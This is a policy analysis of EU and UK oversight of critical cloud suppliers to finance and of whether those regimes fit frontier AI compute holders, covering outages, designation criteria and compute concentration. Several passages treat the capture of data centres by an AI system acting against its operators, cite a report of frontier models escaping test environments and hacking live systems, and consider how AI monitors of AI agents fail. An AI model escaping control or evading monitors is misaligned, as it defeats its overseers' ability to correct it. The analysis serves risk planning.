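# Critical third-party oversight of cloud providers in EU and UK finance as a model for AI compute

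## Why financial regulators began to oversee cloud companies

Under critical third-party oversight, financial authorities directly supervise companies that are not banks or insurers but that many banks and insurers depend on. In both the European Union and the United Kingdom, public authorities name a short list of suppliers, the "critical third parties", whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Regulators then examine how well those suppliers would keep their services running. The EU has 19 suppliers on its list and the UK, which named its first in July 2026, has four, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

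Large cloud companies prompted much of the concern, and several of them also own a lot of the hardware that runs the most capable AI models. The financial regimes are therefore an obvious place to look for ways a government might supervise the holders of AI computing power. The fit is imperfect because their designers had payments and bank records in mind and worried mostly about the effects of supplier outages.

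### Cloud computing and the banks

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over a network instead of buying and running the machines. Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, written for the US standards agency, describes a shared pool of resources that customers can draw on and release quickly, with hardly any involvement from the provider's staff.

Banks mostly buy cloud services in two forms. With software-as-a-service, the provider runs a finished application and the bank uses it. With infrastructure-as-a-service, the bank rents servers and storage and runs its own programs on them. For *How reliant are banks and insurers on cloud outsourcing?* (2020), the Bank of England surveyed the 30 largest banks and 27 largest insurers it supervises about their use of both. Firms used more software than infrastructure, for tasks ranging from file sharing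 to fraud management, but a few companies already dominated the supply of infrastructure. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) reports that, as of 2020, more than 65% of UK firms used the same four providers for infrastructure.

Banks had good reasons to move to the cloud. The Bank of England's *DP3/22* (2022), a discussion paper issued jointly with the country's other financial regulators, lists lower costs, easier scaling, faster launches of new products and greater resilience. A bank's own systems are often old, while a cloud provider employs security specialists and can spread data across several regions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, outside technology suppliers also helped financial firms switch quickly to remote working. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had made a similar point in *Third-party dependencies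 in cloud services* (2019).

A bank that leaves its ageing server room for a large cloud provider probably becomes safer, but if many banks move to the same provider, they can all go offline at once. Suppose forty banks each have a data centre that fails on one random day a year. Together they lose forty bank-days a year, and more than two of them are almost never down at once. If all forty move to one provider that fails one day every four years, the average loss falls to ten bank-days a year, but each failure takes down all forty banks on the same day, and none of them can serve customers or stand in for another.

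### What bank-by-bank supervision missed

Bank supervisors traditionally watch solvency, meaning whether a bank's assets exceed its debts by enough to absorb losses. They require banks to hold capital, and they run stress tests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2021) gives the interim results of a test of whether banks could keep lending through a very severe economic downturn. A bank can pass that test and still be unable to make a payment because a computer system has failed.

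EU lawmakers thought the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis had left the rules on technology risk underdeveloped. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they observed that earlier rules often dealt with this risk by making banks hold capital against it. Capital covers the losses from an outage but does not restore the service.

Operational resilience is the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption while continuing to deliver important services. UK regulators began developing rules for it in 2018. The rules require a firm to identify the services whose interruption would do serious harm, set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. They are based on the assumption that disruption will eventually happen, and they apply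 in full even when the firm has outsourced the work.

Such rules are sensible, but they work one firm at a time. A bank knows its own contracts but not its rivals', so it cannot tell whether its backup provider is the main provider for other banks. Even if it knew, it could do little, because it has no say over which providers other banks use. Firms had also told the regulators that they struggled to negotiate with some suppliers, and EU lawmakers noted that firms had difficulty enforcing audit rights even when their contracts contained them. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a news conference in July 2021 that market power in the cloud could take the form of "secrecy, opacity", with customers denied what they needed to monitor the risk, the trade publication Computing reported.

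Supervisors also had little oversight of suppliers. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, could demand information from a supplier only if the service or its failure was likely to seriously threaten the stability of the financial system. It could not set standards for suppliers or require them to take part in tests. In the EU, national supervisors mostly lacked the means to find out which suppliers their banks had in common.

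Concentration is the dependence of many customers on few providers. Under DORA's definition, the dependence must also be deep enough that a provider's failure could stop a financial firm from carrying out critical functions or endanger the EU's financial stability. A supplier is systemically important if its failure would damage the system and not only its own customers. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the UK's legal test, which is whether failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Ministers must consider how much those services matter to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that buy them. Size alone is not decisive, because a small company could meet the test if every clearing house needed its one product, while a very large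 one might not if its products were easy to replace.

### From watching to legislating

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, asked in June 2017 for yearly updates on the cyber resilience of important companies outside financial regulation. In November 2018 it began to watch cloud providers closely, reasoning that a cyber-attack on one could interrupt vital services at several firms. In 2019 a committee of MPs urged the government to work out how to regulate cloud providers. After the pandemic began, financial firms accelerated their plans to rely on the cloud.

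In a July 2021 report, the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could increase the risk to financial stability unless regulators directly oversaw the resilience of those services. It also acknowledged that financial regulators could do only so much without a framework covering other sectors and cooperation across borders. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2021), published that October, lists the tools the committee wanted: a way to designate suppliers as critical, resilience standards for them, and tests.

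The Treasury adopted the plan in its June 2022 policy statement, and Parliament enacted it in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Act lets the Treasury designate suppliers, and lets the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices conduct in financial markets, make rules for those suppliers and investigate them. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it.

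The EU followed a similar path somewhat faster. In April 2019, its three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, jointly called for a law on technology risk in finance. The European Parliament and the Council adopted such a law, DORA, on 14 December 2022. It entered into force on 16 January 2023 and has applied since 17 January 2025, which gave everyone two years to prepare. DORA places duties on almost every kind of financial firm, in a sector of roughly 22,000 firms, and creates a separate framework for the three authorities to oversee critical suppliers.

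Both regimes are narrower than general regulation of cloud companies. UK regulators said from the start that they would oversee only the services a supplier provides to finance, not its business with hospitals or retailers. Every bank remains responsible for its own choice of supplier. EU lawmakers considered strict caps on how much a firm could depend on one provider but decided against them for the time being, because they thought caps might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. They also wrote that nobody should regard the oversight framework as a new model for EU supervision in other areas of finance, which is a reason for caution about extending it to other fields.

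Regulators acted without a cloud disaster to prompt them. As late as March 2024, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) reported that operational incidents in finance had not yet done material harm to financial stability. Regulators reasoned that resilient firms do not make a resilient system if they share a weakness. This reasoning is strong, but it means the regimes began without past catastrophes to measure them against, and similar rules for AI would start in much the same position.

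### Frontier compute and who holds it

In AI, "compute" means computing capacity, especially that of the specialised chips developers need to train models and run them for users. Frontier compute is the part used for the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

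Few organisations can pay for this. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI puts investment across the AI industry at close to $1 trillion a year. As spending has grown, the combined share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These shares are estimates based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and they exclude chips smuggled into China, but there is little doubt that the combined share has risen.

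A frontier compute holder is an organisation that controls a large share of AI chips, which it can rent out or keep for its own use. Oracle mainly rents out its chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they depend on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an online dataset, lists Meta as having no cloud division as of early 2026. Meta uses its chips for its own AI laboratory and for the systems that select content and advertisements. Google both rents out chips and uses them itself, on an enormous scale. A holder's use of its chips can also change quickly. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI and its data centres, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

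Financial oversight of suppliers is based on the customers they serve. A company that rents out AI computing capacity is much like a bank's cloud provider, with contracts that a regulator can read and clients who can plan for its failure. A company that uses all its chips itself has no compute customers. The UK test depends on how many financial firms a supplier serves, and EU lawmakers exempted suppliers that work predominantly for their own corporate group. Under criteria copied from either regime, a company could run one of the largest AI clusters in the world for its own purposes and never be designated for oversight.

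### An advantage that can be lost

There are serious reasons to welcome a few large, law-abiding organisations holding so much of the world's compute. A hostile group needs chips to train a dangerous model, and an AI system acting against its operators needs machines to run copies of itself. The smaller the share of compute they can get, the less they can do, while lawful organisations can use their larger share to find and repair software flaws or monitor other AI systems. Concentration also helps governments up to a point, since they can deal with five companies more easily than with five hundred.

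All of this depends on the holders keeping their compute, and the larger a holder is, the more depends on it. Financial regulators call a supplier a single point of failure when its loss stops everything that depends on it because nothing can replace it in time. Each large compute holder is a single point of failure for its own tenants, and perhaps for any defensive work that runs only on its machines, even though the other holders would keep operating.

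A holder of compute can lose its capacity in an outage, when nobody can use it, or in a capture, when control passes to an adversary, an insider or an AI system acting against its operators. A capture does more damage because the other side gains the capacity that the holder loses. In an invented example, law-abiding organisations hold 90 units of compute and an adversary holds 10, a ratio of nine to one. If an outage takes out a holder with 30 units, the ratio falls to six to one until the machines restart. If the adversary captures those 30 units instead, it has 40 against 60, and the ratio falls to three to two.

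Financial regulators designed their regimes mainly with outages in mind. DORA counts unauthorised use of a system as a cyber-attack, but its drafters described harm to the continuity of financial services and to public trust in them, not harm done to outsiders with the supplier's own machines. It is still unclear how much each part of the financial model, from designation to sanctions, would protect against an outage at a frontier compute holder, and whether any part would help prevent the capture of its compute.

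## What happens when one large compute holder fails

A large compute holder can fail because its software breaks, somebody attacks its data centres, or a company or government withdraws the service. It can also fail because somebody takes control of the machines and keeps them running for other purposes. These failures differ in how much of the holder they affect, how long they last and who can end them. Most of the well-documented cases come from general cloud computing, where they affected banks, shops and tax offices. They are still relevant to AI because Amazon, which owned the cloud in the largest case, is also one of Anthropic's two main suppliers of compute.

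### Faults in software

On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a disruption in northern Virginia that lasted more than 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). It began in the software that manages the network addresses programs use to reach DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. Amazon traced the outage to a previously unnoticed race condition, a defect that causes trouble only when two processes run in a particular order, according to InfoQ's *AWS DynamoDB outage postmortem* (2025). Programs could not find the database, and because other Amazon services rely on DynamoDB, customers also had trouble starting new virtual machines, the rented slices of a server on which they run their own programs.

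The Amazon outage affected over 1,000 companies, and users sent more than 6.5 million fault reports to the website Downdetector, according to an early count in MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*. In the UK, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, all part of Lloyds Banking Group, could not reach their online accounts. The outage also disrupted the websites of the tax authority and National Rail, and the London Stock Exchange Group's data feed. The three banks' services came back after several hours, according to IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. A minister later told Parliament that Amazon had restored all its services by that evening.

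The fault was in one American region, and most of Amazon's data centres elsewhere kept working, but it still stopped services at British banks and a British tax office. Computer Weekly reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the Treasury the same day to ask whether it was worried that important parts of the country's IT were hosted abroad. She also asked why it had not yet designated Amazon or any other technology company. In other respects, the financial regimes are best at addressing this sort of failure, because the cause was technical, the owner badly wanted to fix it, and a customer could have prepared for a day without the service.

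The July 2024 failure began at CrowdStrike, a security software company rather than a cloud provider, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at companies around the world. Those companies had different owners, data centres and cloud contracts, and a bank that had spread its work over two cloud providers could still have had CrowdStrike's software on both. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes lessons for operational resilience post-CrowdStrike* summarises the practical lessons the UK's Financial Conduct Authority drew, including that firms should test updates before installing them and consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. If 2% of machines get an update first, a bad one crashes only those machines. The delay for the other 98% matters when the update is meant to block an attack already under way.

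### Damage to buildings

Outages caused by physical damage last longer. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon warned that the type of damage would make recovery slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), citing Amazon's status page, reported that the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to put out the fires caused further damage in some places. About 60 AWS services in the region went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. People lost access to banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery. Services were still disrupted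 on 11 March, ten days after the attack, according to one account, *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

Customers had reported outages in two separate clusters of the UAE data centres. Cloud companies sell such clusters so that a customer with copies of its system in two of them should survive a fire or a power cut in one. This arrangement protects against accidents, but it is much less effective against an enemy who can target both clusters.

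*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a US think tank, calls Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. According to the report, Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the United States hosted military and intelligence work there. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. An ordinary business renting space in such a data centre can therefore lose its service because of who the other tenants are, or who an attacker thinks they are, and it has no way to check either.

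One building is still a small part of a large holder. Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with a combined 12 million or so H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The average site therefore has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world total. Some sites are much larger. The one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to have more computing power than all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*). Replacing a site after a total loss might take about as long as building a new one, which *The Compute Coalition* estimates at about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, about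 22 in the UAE, and longer in most other countries. A damaged building with its grid connection intact should reopen sooner, but its chips would need replacing in a market where demand already exceeds supply.

### Intrusion, withdrawal and capture

Hackers can do similar damage from a distance. In 2024, a group associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre that served Russian military, energy and telecoms operators, according to the American Security Project. Attackers may also target the utilities a data centre depends on. Large sites can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, and a cooling failure can destroy the hardware. US officials reported in February 2024 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had kept access to American water, energy, transport and communications networks for at least five years, so that they could disrupt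 them in a conflict over Taiwan. One such group, Volt Typhoon, spent ten months inside the network of a small municipal power and water utility in Massachusetts. Small utilities may well be the weakest point of the data centres they supply.

In a withdrawal, customers lose access to compute that still works. A cloud company might drop a tenant after a dispute, or favour its own AI lab when chips are short. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while Google DeepMind competes with it. Governments can also force a withdrawal. After the first fire in the UAE, the authorities cut the power to a cluster of Amazon data centres, Fintech News Middle East reported. UK regulators can bar a critical third party that breaks the rules from serving financial firms. A US government order could affect far more machines than drone attacks could, since the United States hosted around 75% of the world's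 high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the EU less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

A withdrawal can also single out one customer, and engineers cannot repair it. Spare machines at the same company don't help, because the company is refusing service. But the machines still exist, and the holder can put them to other uses the same day. A withdrawal mostly changes who has compute, so the public may lose little if the next user is as law-abiding as the last.

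When a compute holder is captured, its machines keep running under someone else's control. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project found breaches by insiders to be five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, and no US federal rule requires background checks for everybody with access to an AI data centre. The intruder could also be an AI system. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* mentioned in August 2026 that frontier models had been escaping their test environments and hacking live systems on the internet, though that is far short of running a data centre.

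None of the incidents above was the capture of a large compute holder, but this offers little reassurance. Nobody has to report physical intrusions at American data centres, so few become known, and an intruder who wants the computing power has every reason to keep customers' services working normally. A capture could also affect more sites than a drone strike, because large holders save money by having a small staff manage many sites with one set of administrative tools, and whoever controls those tools controls the sites. The intruder could also do harm without training a model. Switching heavy workloads on and off could make one data centre's power use jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the electricity grid.

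### How much one holder has

The damage depends on how much compute the failed holder had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world's total. Nearly 4 million of them (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from TPUs, which Google designs itself. The other four big American owners rely mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American holders, though this excludes smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

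If all of Google failed, three of the five leading AI developers that Epoch AI tracks would lose some or most of their compute at the same time. Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, used an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though the true figure could be a million higher. Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, and Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company. OpenAI would probably avoid the worst effects, since it rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

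Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or is used to select the posts and advertisements people see.

Figures for the general cloud market measure what businesses spend on rented computing of every kind, not who holds AI compute. In the third quarter of 2026 businesses spent $168 billion, of which Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and Oracle 4%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The two kinds of figure are easy to mix up. When a US House subcommittee held a hearing in May 2026 on whether AI data centres should count as critical infrastructure, ClearanceJobs illustrated the risk with the 63% market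 share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is close to their share of cloud spending. That share is a poor guide to who holds AI chips, because Meta has a great many and does not appear in the cloud ranking, while Anthropic has hardly any of its own and 2% of the cloud market. A regulator who went by AI compute rather than cloud revenue would start with Google instead of Amazon.

In its ownership estimates, Epoch AI counts most chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and it assigns ownership informally where several investors share a data centre. The ranking of the largest owners is probably right, but the estimates are too imprecise for a legal threshold that depends on the second digit.

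### Outage and capture compared

In the same hypothetical as before, the law-abiding organisations, here called the defenders, have 90 units of compute and a hostile actor has 10. The holder that fails has 30 units, slightly more than Google's real share. This time the hostile actor may also capture only part of those units.

| What happens | Defenders | Hostile actor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
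| The 30-unit holder has an outage | 60 | 10 | 6 to 1 |
| The hostile actor captures 10 of its units | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| The hostile actor captures all 30 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 to 1 |

If defenders hold D units of compute, a hostile actor holds H, and x of the defenders' units fail, the ratio of defenders' to hostile compute becomes (D − x)/H after an outage and (D − x)/(H + x) after a capture. With D = 90, H = 10 and x = 30, an outage lowers the ratio from 9 to 6. A capture lowers it to 1.5, and most of that drop comes from the hostile actor's compute rising from 10 units to 40.

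A small capture can therefore do as much harm as a large outage. If the hostile actor takes only 4.3 units, a seventh of the holder's compute, the defenders have 85.7 units against 14.3, the same 6 to 1 ratio as if the whole holder had gone offline. The gap between capture and outage is widest when the hostile actor starts with very little compute, as concentration in law-abiding hands is supposed to ensure.

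An operator who discovers a full capture and cuts the power therefore improves the ratio from 1.5 to 1 back to 6 to 1. Financial regulators ask suppliers to keep services running, but in this case stopping the service is safer.

The ratio is a crude measure. It assumes that the hostile actor can use stolen chips as well as their owner could, and a thief who must stay hidden probably cannot. It also counts every defender's unit as doing defensive work, when much of that compute is busy with advertisements and chatbots. Correcting for this would make the captured units matter more, since the hostile actor can use all of them to attack. How long the intruder holds the units also matters. An intruder with 30 units for an afternoon could not do much training, but could copy valuable models or run a great many attacks at once.

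### When two providers fail together

The usual protection against an outage is a second provider, but this helps less if both providers can fail for the same reasons. If two hypothetical providers each have a 1% chance of failing in any given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. That is once in 10,000 years on average.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's failures come from a cause that takes down both, such as a bad update to software they both use. Reliability engineers estimate the chance of a double failure with a simple formula:

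βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p, the yearly chance that a given provider fails, is 0.01, and β (beta), the fraction of failures with a shared cause, is 0.1. The first term, βp, is the chance that a shared cause stops both providers during the year, which is 0.001. The second term is the chance that both fail independently, each for its own reasons. That chance is (1 − β)p, or 0.009, for each provider, and squaring it gives 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times the chance of a double failure if all failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the first term.

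For a customer the difference is larger still. Two independent failures in one year will usually fall on different days, so the customer can use whichever provider is working. If each failure lasts a day, both providers would be down on the same day about once in 3.65 million years (1/365 of 0.01% a year). A shared cause stops both together about once in a thousand years. Adding a third provider hardly changes this if the same cause would stop it too.

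Nobody knows the true value of β for compute holders, and one tenth is only an illustration. There are many possible shared causes of failure, and the CrowdStrike update was one. American Security Project warns that power and cooling controls come from a small set of vendors. Four of the five largest American holders depend mainly on one chip company. Holders also rent from each other. Microsoft gets some of its AI compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it on, so a developer with contracts at Microsoft and one of those companies might be relying on the same building for both. A bank or an AI developer could discover this only if the providers told it, but regulators can ask all of them.

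### Which uses can wait

UK rules make a bank decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable. AI workloads can be sorted quite well the same way, with tolerable disruptions ranging from seconds to months.

Model training can be delayed by an outage without losing most of the work, because developers save a copy of the unfinished model at intervals and can resume from the last one. They lose the length of the outage and any unsaved work. The cost is mainly commercial. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so an outage as long as Amazon's in October 2025 would cost it around $4 million in lost sales. Experiments can also be delayed, and according to Epoch AI they used more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did.

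The effects of an outage on inference, which means running finished models for users, are harder to generalise about. Someone who wants help with a letter can wait until tomorrow, but other uses are more urgent. US public bodies have documented more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which a system's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people or national security, and AI agents already handle tasks in emergency response, transport, banking and healthcare. Human staff could take over some of these services for a day, provided they are still employed and remember how to do the work. That fallback will probably get weaker as more organisations rely on AI, so an outage that is tolerable today may not be tolerable in three years.

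When an outage takes down the AI models used for cyber defence, searching old software for flaws can usually wait a few days, but watching a network for intruders cannot, because an attacker can choose to strike during the outage. An attacker might even cause the outage, which is one reason to worry more about a cyber-attack on a compute holder than about an accident of the same length.

Companies also use AI models to monitor other AI systems, and the urgency of a failure then depends on where each one runs. If the monitor and the agents it watches share a data centre, an outage stops both, so no agents run unmonitored. If only the monitor is at the failed holder, the agents keep running unmonitored unless their operator has set them to stop when the monitor fails to respond. Sharing a data centre is safer in an outage, but an intruder who took control of it would control both the agents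 and the monitor.

A developer can also make room for urgent work by pausing work that can wait. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest for inference. In principle, if contracts and software allowed it, OpenAI could have paused research and training for a day and used that half to run defensive models while another compute holder recovered.

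## How a provider is designated as critical

A supplier comes under either financial regime only when an authority names it on a list. In the EU, three supervisory authorities draw up the list by applying numerical thresholds to data from financial firms and then using their judgement. In the UK, ministers decide, usually on the regulators' advice. Both procedures start from what would happen to the supplier's financial customers if the service stopped.

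### What the EU authorities count

DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The firm marks the contracts that support a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. On the standard form, the firm also lists the subcontractors involved in those services and states how hard each supplier would be to replace. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three authorities, who can then see which suppliers appear repeatedly.

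Article 31 of DORA requires the authorities to consider how much harm a large failure at the provider would do to financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 22.2.2024 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2024) turns these four criteria into a two-step test.

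| Criterion | Step one: thresholds | Step two: judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a failure | The supplier supports critical functions at 10% or more of the firms in at least one category, and those firms hold 10% or more of the category's assets | How badly an interruption would hurt those firms, and whether the service depends on the same subcontractors |
| Importance of customers | Among banks: one global systemically important bank, or three other systemically important banks, or one of those with a score above 3,000. Among other firms: one systemic market infrastructure operator, or three other systemic firms | How far the customers depend on one another |
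| Critical functions | No separate threshold | Whether the service is critical to the customers' activities |
| Substitutability | For 10% or more of the firms in a category, either no other supplier has the capacity to provide the service, or moving to one would be highly difficult | Whether real alternatives exist |

Global systemically important banks are those whose failure would endanger the financial system worldwide. The "other" systemically important banks matter to the EU or to one country. Supervisors score them on a scale up to 10,000, so a bank above 3,000 dominates its home market. Market infrastructure operators are stock exchanges, clearing houses, securities depositories and trade repositories. Critical functions have no separate threshold because step one counts only services that support them.

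Oddly, a supplier can miss the threshold in the first row even if its customers hold half of a sector's assets. If a category contains 500 insurers and the supplier runs critical systems for the 45 largest, it serves only 9% of them by number. With five more customers of any size, it would pass. It could also qualify through another category. Where a category has only fifteen members, as with some kinds of market infrastructure, two customers are enough to pass 10% by number.

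The authorities go on to step two only for suppliers that meet the thresholds under all three numerical criteria. They can therefore use their judgement to keep a supplier off the list, but not to add one that missed a threshold.

Several respondents to the authorities' 2023 public consultation thought the 10% threshold was too low and would produce a very long list. Some wanted to start with a higher figure that would capture the largest suppliers, then lower it later. The Commission kept 10%. The first list had 19 suppliers, so the fear was probably exaggerated, though the authorities could also have used step two to keep the list short. Other respondents objected that comparable data on market share would be hard to gather, because a supplier may dominate one narrow service and be unimportant in the rest, and this objection applies almost unchanged to compute.

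The authorities assess a corporate group as a whole. They also assess subcontractors and can designate them in their own right, so a supplier that has no contract with any bank can still be designated if enough banks' services rely on it.

### Hearing the supplier, and the ways in and out

When the authorities conclude that a supplier is critical, they notify it. The supplier has six weeks to send a reasoned statement, and the authorities may ask for more information. They make the final decision through their joint committee, on the recommendation of a forum of national supervisors. Oversight starts no later than a month after they notify the supplier of the decision. One authority becomes the Lead Overseer, depending on whether banks, insurers or securities firms hold the most assets among the supplier's customers. The authorities update the published list every year.

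A supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, and the authorities must decide within six months.

DORA also excludes four kinds of supplier, even if they meet the criteria for designation. The authorities cannot designate a financial firm that sells technology to other financial firms, since it already has a supervisor. They also cannot designate a supplier that central banks already oversee, one that mainly serves financial firms in its own group, or one that works in a single EU country for firms active only in that country.

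The European Supervisory Authorities also cannot designate an intra-group provider, which DORA defines as a company that belongs to a financial group and mainly serves financial firms in that group. Many large banks have such a company to run their computers. The exclusion makes sense in banking because the bank's own supervisor can already examine that company. It would make little sense for AI, because a company that trains models on its own chips also serves its own group but has no equivalent of a bank supervisor.

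### The British procedure

In the UK, the legal test is whether, in the Treasury's opinion, a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The test has no numerical thresholds.

The regulators normally start the process with a recommendation, though the Treasury can act without one. According to HM Treasury's guidance, officials first decide whether the recommendation has merit. If it does, they write to the company and invite formal representations, usually over three months. They must consult the regulators and the company, and may consult other departments. They then weigh the evidence against the legal test and generally decide within another three months, so the whole process takes about six. Ministers designate the company by regulations, which are public but which Parliament does not debate or approve. The regulators review the list of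 designated companies and can recommend removing one. The guidance describes no way for a company to volunteer.

The Treasury designates a legal entity. The regulators oversee only that entity's systemic services to finance, according to the notes to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The decision letter tells the company which of its services the Treasury considers material, and the regulators review that selection from time to time. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that designation is not the same as authorisation, the permission a bank needs to do business. The Treasury also told MPs that designation implies no judgement on how good, secure or reliable a supplier's services are, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes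 first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026).

This limit reduces the burden on companies and stops financial regulators from drifting into supervising the whole cloud industry. It also leaves most AI compute outside the regulators' interest. They can ask Google Cloud how it would keep a British bank's payment system running, but they have no obvious reason to ask who can reassign the chips that Google DeepMind uses for research, even if the same staff manage both with the same tools.

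### Who is on the lists

The EU authorities published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025, ten months after DORA began to apply. The securities regulator ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the providers' services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and MLex's *AWS, Microsoft, others named key financial services providers by EU regulators* (2025) also names Orange and SAP.

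| List | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| EU, November 2025 (19) | Cloud and software: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP. IT services: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services. Telecoms: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange. Data centres: Equinix, InterXion. Financial data and software: Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| UK, July 2026 (4) | Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Oracle Corporation UK Limited |
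| UK, November 2026 (5) | BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg L.P., Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions, Form3 UK |

The UK took longer, and the Treasury designated no providers until July 2026, when it chose the largest cloud providers to British finance. It then designated five more firms, which mostly supply specialised financial software and data. On 17 November, Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that this brought the total to nine and that the government still expects the number to remain small, although the law sets no maximum.

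Designation applies only to particular services. In the case of BlackRock, the asset manager, regulators are presumably concerned with Aladdin, its investment management software, which many other financial institutions use. The designation gives them no new power over BlackRock's funds. Some suppliers also depend on others. Form3, which processes payments, runs its service across several cloud providers at once.

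The two data-centre companies on the EU's list of critical providers rent out space, power and connections, and their customers usually bring their own machines. So the EU has accepted that a building's owner can be critical even if it owns none of the computers inside. A compute regime would need the same principle, because the building's owner, the owner of the chips and the developer who uses them are often three different companies.

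Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five largest American owners of AI compute, are on both lists. Meta, the other, is on neither, so a government that used the lists as a register of compute holders would miss one of the largest.

### Whether AI developers will join them

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers. In April the Treasury replied that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year. Morrison Foerster links the July designations to the committee's report and to the outage of October 2025.

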